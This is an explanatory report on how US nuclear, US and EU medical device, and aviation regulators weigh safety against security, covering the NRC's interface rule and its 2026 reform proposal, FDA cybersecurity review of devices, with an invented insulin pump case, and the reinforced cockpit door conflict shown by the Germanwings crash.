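In 2009 the NRC added section 73.54 to its security rules. The section requires plants to protect the digital systems behind their safety, security and emergency functions against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat. The NRC had first proposed putting these requirements in its physical security rule, but gave them their own section so that it could later extend them to other kinds of facility. Operating plants had to submit a cybersecurity plan within 180 days of the rule's effective date, and the approved plan became part of the plant's licensing basis.

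Regulatory Guide 5.71, issued in 2010, describes one way to comply. A team at the plant identifies the critical digital equipment and places it behind layers of network protection. Data can flow out of the most important systems but not into them. The team then applies a catalogue of security controls, or justifies an alternative where a control doesn't fit.

The NRC revised Regulatory Guide 1.152 again in July 2011 and took malicious acts out of the safety review. The review still covers what the NRC calls a secure development and operational environment. Developers must keep unwanted and undocumented code out of the system, and plants must prevent accidental access or faulty connected equipment from disturbing it.

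If a technician plugs a maintenance laptop into the wrong protection channel, the safety reviewer asks whether the mistake could change the pressure limit. The cybersecurity programme must address the case where someone has deliberately infected the laptop. A key switch that blocks all changes during operation might prevent both problems, but the plant must justify it under each set of rules. The FAA's proposed cybersecurity rule would separate accidental from deliberate acts in much the same way.

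The NRC also reviews safety and security at different times. If a plant needs a licence amendment to install a new digital protection system, NRC staff review the safety case before approving the amendment. They don't repeat the cybersecurity review for each system. Instead, the plant applies its approved cybersecurity plan to the new equipment, and NRC inspectors check its work later. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA examines the security evidence for a modification before approving it.

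### The interface rule, clause by clause

These separate procedures could allow a change that was sound on one track to cause trouble on the other. After 2001, NRC staff saw this risk while reviewing new security plans and watching mock attacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, and a Californian citizens' group had also petitioned the agency to make plants check proposed changes for their effect on protection against sabotage. The outcome was section 73.58, the NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), which has four short clauses:

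- Clause (a) applies the rule to every operating power reactor with a licence under Part 50 or Part 52.
- Clause (b) contains the duty. Before changing the plant's configuration, its conditions or its security, the company must assess and manage possible harm to safety and to security, including the emergency plan.
- Clause (c) defines the changes that count. It covers both planned work and work that arises unexpectedly, and its examples include physical modifications, new procedures, maintenance, restrictions on access and changes to guards' assignments.
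- Clause (d) covers conflicts. The company must tell the appropriate staff and take measures that keep both safety and security at the level the regulations require.

The rule applies in both directions, so a new fence needs a safety check and a new pipe needs a security check. It ranks neither safety nor security above the other. It does not require the company to obtain the NRC's consent, and each plant chooses its own method.

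Regulatory Guide 5.74, the NRC's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015), describes how a plant can comply. An engineer without access to Safeguards Information may not know where the guards' lines of fire run, so people who know the security programme should review proposed changes in 13 areas, from maintenance and fire protection to chemistry. The guide's examples of conflicts include trailers that block a camera's view, a chemical tank beside a protected firing position, and firefighting routes that cross the lines of fire. Plants should also consider how new cybersecurity measures affect the safety analysis. At least every 24 months, plants must audit how well the interface works.

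### A scaffold under both rules

In a hypothetical example, a plant has to replace a leaking valve high on the outside wall of the building that houses an emergency cooling pump. Contractors want to put up a scaffold for six weeks.

Changes that affect safety usually go through section 50.59, which lets a company alter its plant without NRC approval if the effect on safety is small enough. The company's staff decide whether the rule applies, then screen the change for whether it could harm a function that the safety analysis relies on. If it could, they evaluate it against eight criteria. Four concern more than minimal increases in the likelihood or consequences of accidents and equipment malfunctions already analysed. The others cover new types of accident, malfunctions with new results, the limits that protect barriers such as the fuel tubes, and changes in the method of analysis. If the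 change meets any of the eight, the company needs a licence amendment.

The scaffold doesn't have to be evaluated against the eight criteria, because NRC guidance exempts maintenance, and certain temporary modifications, that the plant expects to last less than 90 days. A separate maintenance rule still requires the plant to manage the risk of the work. The engineers check that the scaffold couldn't fall on the pump's pipes in a storm or an earthquake and that operators can still reach any valves they might need to turn by hand. Once the contractors brace it against the wall at the engineers' request, it meets the safety requirements.

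Section 73.58 has no 90-day exception, so the plant must also assess how the scaffold affects security. The security staff find that an intruder could climb it to a roof hatch, that its plastic sheeting hides part of the wall from a camera, and that its poles stand in a guard's line of fire. They ask for an extra officer and a temporary camera, and have the contractors remove the ladders every night. These measures must be ready before the work starts. If the security staff also wanted a locked fence around the scaffold, the safety staff would need to check that it would not delay an operator going to a valve.

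A temporary vehicle barrier would start as a security change. Section 50.54(p) lets a company change its security plan without prior approval if the change does not make the plan less effective. Concrete blocks across a road would easily meet that test because they strengthen the defences. Only the interface rule requires the plant to check whether a fire engine can still get through.

### The screening shortfall

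Many plants already had a procedure for section 50.59, and the original 2009 version of Regulatory Guide 5.74 named it as one possible model for screening changes under the interface rule. In June 2014 NRC staff wrote in the *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* that inspectors had noted that a plant using the 50.59 process as its filter could miss short temporary changes. The 90-day exception would screen out the six-week scaffold, and nobody would consider its effect on security. The staff noted that Part 73 has no such exception and concluded that the duty applies at all times.

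The exception makes more sense for safety than for security. A pipe break is unlikely to happen during any particular six weeks, so a brief change adds little to the risk of an accident, but an attacker who knows about the scaffold can time an attack for those weeks.

The staff wrote that plants "may have a process shortfall" but did not say how many or cite a case in which a missed change had weakened a site's defences. The remedy was modest. Under the revised guide of April 2015, plants are to deal with the security effects of short maintenance and temporary modifications before the work begins, through the 50.59 process or another one such as work control. The guide also includes more sample screening questions. The NRC described the revision as administrative, and the guide still lists the 50.59 process as a possible model.

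### Reform since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months, or 23 November 2026, for final rules. The agency missed both deadlines for its security rules. It published the proposal on 26 June 2026, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, projected the final rule for 12 January 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, section 73.58 remains binding.

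Part 53, a new licensing route that Congress had called for by law, became final on 30 March 2026. It suits reactor types that fit badly under the older rules, which were written for large water-cooled plants. Part 53 requires designers to consider safety and security together. It also comes with alternative security rules, section 73.100 for physical protection and section 73.110 for cybersecurity, which scale requirements to the harm an attack could do. The NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Requirements for Physical Protection of Licensed Activities*, a draft from before the final rule, described how a plant that met a limit on consequences could avoid the sabotage requirements altogether.

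In June, the NRC (2026) proposed offering these alternatives to new applicants under Parts 50 and 52 and loosening the main physical security rule, section 73.55.

| Matter | Rules in force | Proposal of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard the defences must meet | High assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| What the defences must prevent | Significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel | A radioactive release above the dose limits used in licensing |
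| Armed responders | At least ten | A number the plant justifies; police may replace guards, with the Commission's approval if the plant relies on outsiders alone |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Review of the security programme | At least every 24 months | At intervals based on risk |
| Safety/security interface | A separate section, 73.58 | One requirement in section 73.55 |

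The change from "high" assurance to "reasonable" assurance, which is already the standard for safety, may matter less than it appears to. The Commission decided in 2016 that the two terms were functionally equivalent and that nobody should apply the security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

The new objective changes more. It would borrow the 25 rem limit from the safety rules, and a plant that adopted it would look for "achievable" target sets. A target set is achievable if attackers could disable it, its loss would push the dose over the limit, and the plant could not make up for that loss in time after stopping the attack. If a plant had no such sets even without guards, alarms or operator action, it would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55, though other rules, such as the one on cybersecurity, would still apply where relevant. If it needed active measures to have none, it would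 keep a reduced programme built around those measures. An error in the safety analysis could then leave a plant with too little protection.

Existing plants could keep their current programmes. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and fatigue rules, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for industry. In the NRC's announcement (NRC, 2026), Chairman Ho K. Nieh argued that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies.

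Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at UCS, rejected this reasoning. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argued that the rule's aim was to save owners money, and that local police have other duties and lack the training to replace a plant's guards. He also objected that the rule would tolerate attacks with a larger release than the Three Mile Island accident. The dose figures support this objection, since the NRC has estimated that nobody at the site boundary received more than 0.1 rem from that accident, and a limit of 25 rem is 250 times higher. His criticism applies only to plants that adopt the new objective, because existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage. Lyman welcomed one part of the proposal, the stronger protection against theft of the more highly enriched uranium fuel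 that many new reactor designs need.

The proposal would also cut back the interface rule. The NRC considers the detail in section 73.58 more suitable for guidance, and would require plants only to evaluate and manage changes so as to prevent or mitigate harm to safety or security. Its description of the new requirement omits the word "before", which the staff relied on in 2014 to insist that short temporary changes also need an assessment. Because the duty would move into section 73.55, a plant exempt from the rest of that section would apparently no longer have it, even though a later modification could invalidate the analysis that justified the exemption. Other parts of the proposal would bring safety and security regulation closer together. Designers under Parts 50 and 52 would have to consider safety and security jointly, and facilities holding certain moderately enriched fuels would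 have to manage conflicts between safety, security and the control of nuclear material.

The proposal would keep the basic approach of section 73.54 on cybersecurity, but a revised Regulatory Guide 5.71 would drop about 19% of the controls. The NRC would also abolish the separate notifications of cyber events. No plant has ever filed one, because plants have used the existing safety and security notifications. The proposal would require them to do so, and which notification applies would depend on the function the event affected.

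The NRC is also changing its organization and oversight. Lyman reports that it has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it set up after the 2001 attacks. The notices for the two security rules are consistent with his account, since one of the contacts for the 2009 rule worked in that office, while those for the 2026 proposal work in the offices for reactors and for nuclear materials. According to Morgan Lewis, the reduction in routine inspection resources is about 38% for safety and 50% for security. Inspectors found the screening shortfall, so a similar gap could now take longer to find.

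The NRC is also revising the safety track. In July 2026 it proposed 17 changes to reactor licensing in one package, by Power Magazine's count. In November it announced a narrower role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission on reactor hazards. The committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

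## How does medical device approval treat safety and cybersecurity?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. It looks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, meaning that its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks and that it does what the manufacturer says. The FDA makes a single decision on safety and cybersecurity, based on separate analyses, as in US civil aviation.

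What the manufacturer has to prove depends on the route to market:

- In a premarket notification, or 510(k), it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. Most devices that need FDA review take this route.
- In a De Novo request, it asks the FDA to classify a new kind of device that poses low to moderate risk and has no predicate.
- In a premarket approval application (PMA), it supplies scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that a high-risk device is itself safe and effective.
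- Under a humanitarian device exemption, it may sell a device for a rare disease without the usual proof of effectiveness.

Many simple products, such as elastic bandages, need no submission.

### From guidance to law

For years the FDA dealt with cybersecurity through nonbinding guidance. Its 2014 guidance covered the security information a submission should contain, and its 2016 guidance covered weaknesses discovered after sale. The device law did not mention cybersecurity, although the FDA's quality rules already required manufacturers to control their designs and validate their software. Meanwhile, attacks began to interrupt care. The WannaCry ransomware hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world in 2017, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital forced it to send patients elsewhere.

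In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect on 29 March 2023 and applies to "cyber devices". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that includes software the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorized, that can connect to the internet, and that has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

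The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the guidance now in force, interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. The phrase covers devices with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, or even a USB or serial port that a technician uses only for servicing. It applies whether or not the manufacturer intended the connection, because a device that can go online may one day do so.

A company that submits a cyber device for review has three main duties:

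- It must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after sale, including how it will disclose them.
- It must run processes that give a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and it must provide patches. Patches for known unacceptable weaknesses follow a regular cycle that the company can justify. Critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risk need a patch as soon as possible.
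- It must supply a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the company can then tell which of its devices contain it.

The government can add requirements by regulation and exempt types of device by publishing a list. The device law prohibits failing to maintain the secure processes or provide the patches, even after the FDA has cleared the device.

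The current guidance dates from 3 February 2026 and replaced a version from June 2025. The revision mostly updated references to match a new quality management rule, which took effect a day earlier and adopts the international standard ISO 13485 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*). The guidance is still not binding and, according to a legal analysis in Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), requires no specific technical measures. It matters in practice because following it is the most obvious way to show compliance with section 524B.

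### Two risk processes

Device manufacturers manage safety risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that uses the conventional measure of risk, the probability and severity of harm. The manufacturer identifies hazards, traces the events by which each could cause injury, estimates and reduces the risk, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The FDA recommends a security risk assessment separate from the safety risk assessment, partly because the two consider different harms. Safety risk management covers injury, damage to property or the environment, and delayed or missed care when a device is unavailable. Security risk management can include indirect harm to patients, such as the theft of a password that someone later uses to change a dose.

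The other reason is that the FDA considers it impossible to work out the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. Security analysts instead assess exploitability, meaning how feasible it is for someone to use a weakness and what technical means they would need. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case or justify a milder assessment that will hold for the device's whole life. If a hired tester manages to break in, the manufacturer should expect others to find it easier over the years. The FDA also wants manufacturers to design out everything in the government's catalogue of weaknesses that attackers already exploit.

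Safety and security assessments differ less over probability when the fault is in software, because safety engineers cannot calculate its likelihood either. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes advised manufacturers to judge risk by severity alone when the probability of harm is unknown. Security analysts still assess how easily a person could cause the failure.

Security concerns change how manufacturers treat ordinary defects. Suppose a patient monitor freezes for a few seconds when two messages happen to arrive together. If this happens once a year, the manufacturer may reasonably list the bug as known and leave it. But an attacker who discovers it can send pairs of messages all night and keep the monitor frozen. The FDA therefore recommends checking unresolved bugs for security effects, and warns that a defect too minor to fix for safety may still need fixing for security.

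For the FDA, the security assessment of a medical device covers failures that people cause "either intentionally or unintentionally", whereas the FAA's proposed rule and the NRC's cybersecurity rule concentrate on deliberate acts and leave mistakes to the safety track. If a nurse accidentally connects an infected USB stick to a device, that mistake belongs in both the security and the safety assessments. This overlap duplicates some work but makes it less likely that both assessments will miss a mistake.

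The FDA still considers security only as it affects a device's safety and effectiveness. It does not assess a manufacturer's business or reputational risks. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA excluded the loss of confidential information from its definition of patient harm, but noted that manufacturers may have duties under health privacy law, which another office enforces. In its 2026 guidance, it asks for confidentiality where disclosure could harm patients, as with the secret keys a device uses to recognize its controller. Aviation authorities treat the passenger credit card reader in much the same way.

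### Links between the processes

The two processes have to exchange results. According to the FDA, they should ensure that a control for one type of risk does not introduce new risks in the other. It refers manufacturers to two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body:

- AAMI TIR57 describes a security risk management process and how it should link to safety risk management in both directions.
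- ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets specific requirements for managing security risk over the whole life of a product, within the framework of ISO 14971.

The FDA's guidance has a similar aim to the NRC's interface rule but less legal force. A nuclear plant must assess every change for its effect on both safety and security, whereas a device manufacturer is following a recommendation. The manufacturer still has to explain part of its process, because the FDA asks how it transfers security risks into the safety assessment.

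### How much evidence the FDA expects

A separate FDA guidance document bases the amount of software documentation a submission needs on the risk posed by a software failure. The amount of security evidence depends instead on the cybersecurity risk, which may be higher or lower. For example, a radiation machine whose software could kill a patient may have few ways in for an attacker, while a device with harmless software may share a hospital network with more dangerous equipment.

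The FDA uses a thermometer to show how a device's security needs depend on its connections and use. A simple thermometer with no connections needs a limited security architecture and few protective measures. If the same thermometer feeds a safety-critical control loop or joins a network, it needs much more. A weakness in a seemingly low-risk device may also give an attacker a route to other devices.

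This is similar to aviation, where a gateway can need only level D software but the highest security assurance level. Unlike DO-356A, the FDA's guidance has no numbered security levels. The manufacturer's own risk assessment determines how much evidence to prepare, so if the assessment misses a route of attack, the manufacturer will also do too little testing. The FDA can ask for more, but only if its reviewers notice what is missing.

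The submission for a connected device would normally include a threat model, a risk assessment, a software inventory, system diagrams and test reports. The threat model should treat the hospital network as hostile and assume that an adversary can alter, drop and replay messages. One diagram should show how the system would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a ward at the same time. Testing should include attempts to break in, and the report should describe how independent the testers were of the developers.

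The FDA recommends less for a device in a clinical trial, though the consent form that participants sign should cover cybersecurity risks.

### An insulin pump in both processes

In this invented example, a wearable pump delivers insulin to people with diabetes. A glucose monitor sends the pump a blood sugar reading by radio every five minutes, and the pump's program adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can leave the patient unconscious or dead within hours. About 50,000 people will use the system.

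**The safety process.** Under ISO 14971, the analysts start from the hazard of an overdose. A faulty monitor could cause one by reporting high blood sugar when the true level is normal. Suppose a dangerously false reading occurs once in 100,000 days of use, and one patient in ten sleeps through the symptoms. With 50,000 users, that would cause about 18 serious injuries a year, a rate the company rejects. It adds an hourly limit on the dose. If the limit fails to prevent the injury one time in 100, serious injuries fall to about one every five and a half years.

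The monitor also adds a checksum to each reading in case radio noise garbles it. The analysts judge errors in the dosing program by severity alone and test that program most thoroughly.

In the security process, the analysts ask who could make the pump give the wrong dose and how. A stranger within radio range could imitate the monitor, or record a genuine high reading and replay it later. A thief could use the patient's password. An intruder in the company's update server could send an altered program to all 50,000 pumps.

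Suppose the company's testers build a working imitation of the monitor in two days from cheap parts. The weakness is easy to exploit and could kill a pump user, so the risk is unacceptable. The analysts can conclude this without estimating how many people would want to poison someone this way. The safety controls offer little protection. An attacker can recalculate the checksum, as on the aircraft gateway, and the FDA warns manufacturers not to rely on such checksums for security. The dose limit was adequate for a single false reading, but an attacker can report high blood sugar hour after hour and keep each dose just below the limit.

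The company adds measures of a kind that the FDA recommends:

- The monitor authenticates each reading with a secret key and includes a number that it uses only once, so a replayed message fails.
- Every pump has its own key, unrelated to its serial number, so someone who takes one pump apart learns nothing about the others.
- The pump installs only updates that carry the company's digital signature.
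- The patient's password cannot change the maximum dose. A clinician must do that and also press a button on the pump itself.

The safety analysts then review the new security measures and find a new hazard. After a patient replaces the monitor, the keys may not match, and the pump will reject genuine readings. If the pump responded by stopping all insulin, the patient's blood sugar would climb for hours. The company instead has the pump continue at a preset background rate and sound an alarm. The safety analysts estimate how often this will happen and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

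Safety analysis also affects security analysis. Because some patients sleep through symptoms, the safety analysts propose sending alarms to a relative's phone. This adds a connection, so the security analysts extend the threat model before the company settles the design. The security analysts also reject a plan to have patients secure their home networks. The FDA accepts that a manufacturer may pass some risk to users, but only if they are fully informed and able to manage it.

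The safety and security files support one application. The FDA can trace a threat, such as the imitation monitor, through the assessment to the protective measure and its test.

### Cybersecurity as part of the safety decision

The FDA argues for deciding on safety and cybersecurity together because an attacker who interferes with a device can make it unsafe or ineffective, so nobody can be reasonably sure that a device is safe without considering its security. For legal support, the FDA relies on a clause that Congress passed with section 524B. The clause preserves the government's authority to ensure that devices are safe and effective, which "may include" ensuring a reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The FDA takes this to mean that it can consider cybersecurity in its decision on any of the main routes to market. The wording supports that reading. It also implies that the agency already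 had this power, since the clause covers devices that the FDA approved or cleared before the law passed.

Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation*, a law firm commentary, concludes that the FDA can now refuse a device on cybersecurity grounds alone. An example from the FDA supports this. A company submits a 510(k) for an alarm in the software of a central nursing station, where staff monitor many patients. A reviewer finds that the alarm lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat and asks for more data. If the answer is inadequate, the FDA would probably find the alarm not substantially equivalent to its predicate, so the company could not market it through the 510(k) route. Even if the alarm worked perfectly in every test without an attacker, it could fail review because staff depend on accurate alarms and someone could exploit the weakness to make them inaccurate.

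A 510(k) normally compares a new device with a predicate, a product that the FDA has already accepted. For security, the FDA also considers threats that have appeared since then, so copying the predicate's protections may not be enough. The agency could turn down the new alarm while hospitals keep using an older one with the same weakness. It could deal with the older alarm only under its powers over devices already on sale.

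### Which changes need new security evidence

A manufacturer that changes a device must first decide whether to submit it again. For 510(k) devices, the test is whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. The FDA says a software change that only strengthens cybersecurity usually needs no new submission, but the manufacturer must check that it has no other effect. If a patch also slowed a pump's response to a low reading, the manufacturer would have to work through the remaining questions on the FDA's flowchart. A patch can also put a patient at risk, as with an update to an implanted pacemaker.

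The FDA's 2016 guidance covers when manufacturers must report a cybersecurity patch. The FDA calls a risk "controlled" when the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low. Patches for controlled risks count as routine improvements, which manufacturers generally need not report. A patch that reduces an uncontrolled risk is a correction, and the reporting rules can apply. The FDA has said it will not enforce some of those rules against companies that follow its other recommendations and take part in a group that shares information about threats.

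If the change needs a submission, section 524B applies to it even if the original device went on sale before 2023. The amount of security evidence needed depends on the change.

| Type of change | Examples | Security evidence in the submission |
|---|---|---|
| May affect cybersecurity | New encryption or login method, new connection, new way of delivering updates | The full set for a cyber device |
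| Unlikely to affect cybersecurity | New material, new sterilization method, new algorithm that leaves the software structure and connections alone | The plan for weaknesses, or a reference to it with any changes; a statement on critical weaknesses and on fixes since the last authorization; the software inventory |

This treatment of algorithm changes could let some security risks go unreviewed. Suppose the pump's old dosing algorithm could raise the dose by at most a fifth after a high reading, and a new one can double it. The connections are the same, so the change falls in the lower row of the table, but a false reading can now do far more harm. The manufacturer's security analysts should catch this if they update their assessment. The FDA also reserves the right to consider known security concerns for any type of change, though it intends to focus its cybersecurity review on changes likely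 to affect security.

### Practice since 2023

The FDA phased in the new law. Until 1 October 2023, it generally did not refuse to accept a submission only because section 524B information was missing, and worked with the company to fill the gaps. Since then, it has expected complete submissions. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that most 510(k)s must now use an electronic template, and that the agency puts a submission on hold if the cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments.

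A hold of this kind shows that a document is missing, not that the device's security is weak, and most of the later exchanges between reviewers and companies are private. The FDA's public 510(k) database lists the devices it has cleared, so there is little public record of devices that it turned down or that companies withdrew over security. Recall records are also incomplete, because companies need not report routine patches. A low number of security recalls could mean that devices are secure or that manufacturers have classed most weaknesses as controlled.

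The best-documented enforcement case came from the Justice Department and did not rely on section 524B. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina settled with the department under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government. A whistleblower alleged that Illumina had ignored security weaknesses in its products and so misrepresented the products to federal agencies. The complaint and the settlement relied on the FDA's older quality system rules, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The settlement does not prove the allegations, but it shows that a manufacturer's security failings can have legal consequences outside device approval. Morgan Lewis expects the explicit duties in section 524B to make such cases easier to bring.

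Some older devices use hardware or software that can no longer be patched. Section 524B applies to them only once a change requires a new submission, and they may then be unable to comply. Manufacturers may have to redesign such devices, Morgan Lewis argues, though its claim that the law has no exceptions is slightly overstated, because the government can exempt types of device. Without an exemption, a company could find it easier to leave an old product alone than to improve it. Guidance on devices that use AI is also unsettled. The FDA plans to finalize its 2025 draft in fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

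### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also covers safety and security in one approval. Under its general safety requirements, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and specify the minimum IT security measures a device needs, such as protection against unauthorized access. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body reviews the evidence. Notified bodies are certification organizations, often private companies, that national authorities designate and manufacturers pay.

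The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of section 524B's software inventory or two patch schedules. European guidance fills in some detail, and manufacturers have general duties to monitor their products after sale. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software inventories and security updates for digital products, but it exempts devices that the Medical Device Regulation covers. EU law therefore sets less specific security requirements for an insulin pump than for a smart speaker, although the notified body must still be satisfied that the pump is safe.

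## What happens when safety and security requirements conflict?

Safety and security measures can undermine each other. Engineers resolve some of these conflicts during design, and nobody keeps a public count of those. Most recorded conflicts led to an accident, an incident or a recall. These cases show how a conflict can survive approval, but not how often this happens.

### The reinforced cockpit door

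After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, a US government team that included aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants agreed that cockpit doors needed strengthening at once. The team judged the added safety risks small compared with the danger of an intruder in the cockpit, and the FAA agreed, according to the *Final Report* (2016) on the Germanwings crash by BEA, the French accident investigation authority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, now requires large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists small-arms fire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock from their seat. The FAA and the European authorities adopted matching rules.

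The safety requirement pulls the other way. If the only pilot in the cockpit loses consciousness, someone outside must be able to get in, so the American and European design rules also demand a means of emergency access. The same authorities therefore approved both requirements, and every door had to meet both. On the Airbus A320, a keypad in the cabin and a switch between the pilots' seats do this:

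- The normal code sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The door stays locked unless a pilot opens it.
- The emergency code sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds. If nobody in the cockpit reacts, the door unlocks for five seconds.
- A pilot who moves the switch to LOCK cancels either request and disables the keypad for five minutes. Each further use of the switch restarts the five minutes.

Without the LOCK position, a hijacker who forced a flight attendant to reveal the emergency code could be inside the cockpit within seconds. But the override is safe only if every pilot who can move the switch can be trusted. An unconscious pilot cannot use the switch to block the code, but a conscious one can, and the system has no way to detect whether that pilot is keeping out a hijacker or the captain.

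On 24 March 2015 Germanwings flight 9525, an A320 with 150 people aboard, was cruising over France from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The captain left the cockpit, and within half a minute the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend. About four minutes after leaving, the captain asked to come back in, and the buzzer sounded once. The crew called on the interphone, knocked, and finally struck the door violently. The aircraft hit a mountainside six and a half minutes after the buzzer, killing everyone aboard. The cockpit door had worked as designed, and a single movement of its lock switch could have disabled the keypad for five of those minutes.

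The cockpit door had also undermined a safety calculation about pilots' health. Medical authorities tolerate a risk of roughly 1% a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. The BEA pointed out that relying on a second pilot works only if that pilot is in the cockpit and the sick pilot is not acting deliberately. It suggested a limit 100 times lower for mental disorders that might lead a pilot to endanger the aircraft, but conceded that this might be hard to reach. The co-pilot had a history of severe depression. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, but neither the airline nor the aviation authorities knew.

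The BEA considered three changes to the door: a fingerprint reader, a key for a pilot leaving the cockpit, and moving the door back to put the lavatory inside the secure area. It concluded that each would either weaken security or add cost with little security benefit. It recommended no change to doors because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat, and wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." Its 11 recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' medical care, medical confidentiality and the loss of income that may discourage pilots from reporting illness.

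The BEA's search of records back to 1980 found a close precedent. In November 2013 the captain of a LAM Mozambique flight, alone in the cockpit, set the aircraft to descend while someone knocked and called outside, and 33 people died. Together the two crashes killed 183 people. Nobody knows how many hijackings the doors have prevented, so these deaths don't show that the doors did more harm than good. The evidence against the approval process is stronger, because the rule-makers had planned for an unconscious pilot but, in the BEA's judgement, had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

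### A second person in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA (2015) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would normally step in and could open the door if something went wrong. This weakened security by giving one more person access to the cockpit. It also would not always stop a determined pilot. In crashes in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994, the captain brought the aircraft down with the co-pilot beside him.

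An EASA task force knew of no incident caused by a flight attendant's presence in the cockpit. FlightGlobal reported that the task force saw no need to change door locks immediately, because the recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit could reduce the risk of someone misusing the locks. The case for leaving the locks unchanged therefore depended partly on a recommendation that airlines did not have to follow.

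Opponents of requiring two people in the cockpit argued that the practice created greater security risks than it removed. In July 2016, after a survey of how it was working, EASA softened its advice and let each airline assess the risks and decide for itself. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, later dropped its two-person rule after concluding that it did not make flights safer.

On 17 February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 205 people aboard left the cockpit over Spain to use the lavatory. Thirty-six seconds later, the co-pilot had a seizure. According to *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024) from Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission, the co-pilot involuntarily switched off one of the flight control computers and pushed a rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. Disconnecting the autopilot with the pedal takes between 450 and 500 newtons,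 but the autopilot stayed on. Air traffic controllers called three times and got no reply.

The captain came back after eight minutes and tried the normal code up to five times, thinking at first that he had mistyped it or that the co-pilot was busy. Almost two and a half minutes passed before he used the emergency code. The co-pilot, pale and sweating, then opened the door by hand before the timer ran out, and the captain landed safely in Madrid. The aircraft had flown unsupervised for about ten minutes.

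The emergency code was adequate this time because nobody inside was resisting, but nobody outside knew there was an emergency. A flight attendant in the cockpit could have raised the alarm and opened the door at once. The debate in 2015 and 2016 had focused on pilots who lock the door on purpose, but the relaxed rule also left the aircraft exposed to an ordinary medical emergency. Such emergencies are rare. A study cited by the Spanish investigators estimated one seizure every four years among 10,000 pilots, and most would happen on the ground or with a colleague present.

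The investigators asked EASA to have airlines reassess the risk. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on 18 May, reinstated the original recommendation. EASA relied on the experience of countries that require the practice, including the United States, China and Japan, and of European airlines that had kept it voluntarily. It found no sign that the second person had introduced risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out. The new version also covers the conflict in more detail. The second person should operate the door and keep clear of the controls, and should not be the senior flight attendant, whom the cabin may need in an emergency. The recommendation is still not binding, and an airline can depart from it if its national authority accepts a documented risk assessment showing an equivalent level of safety.

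The reinforced door is an unusually direct conflict. *Impact of Security Measures on Safety* (September 2025), a study EASA commissioned from outside consultants, concluded that most security measures affect safety indirectly, through workload and divided attention. Before some flights, for example, cabin crew have to search the aircraft for prohibited items and check life jackets, seat belts and exits, often in the same few minutes. Of the crew members surveyed, 77% disagreed that their training dealt effectively with such conflicts. The study drew on 34 interviews and 27 survey replies and found no incident data linking the searches to harm, so it is better evidence of where crews feel strain than of how much danger results.

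### Barriers and guards at nuclear plants

The public evidence on nuclear plants is weaker. The NRC's guide to its interface rule lists the kinds of conflict that plants should look for, but only as general examples, with no plant, date or outcome. These examples show which conflicts concern the regulator, but not whether any has contributed to an accident.

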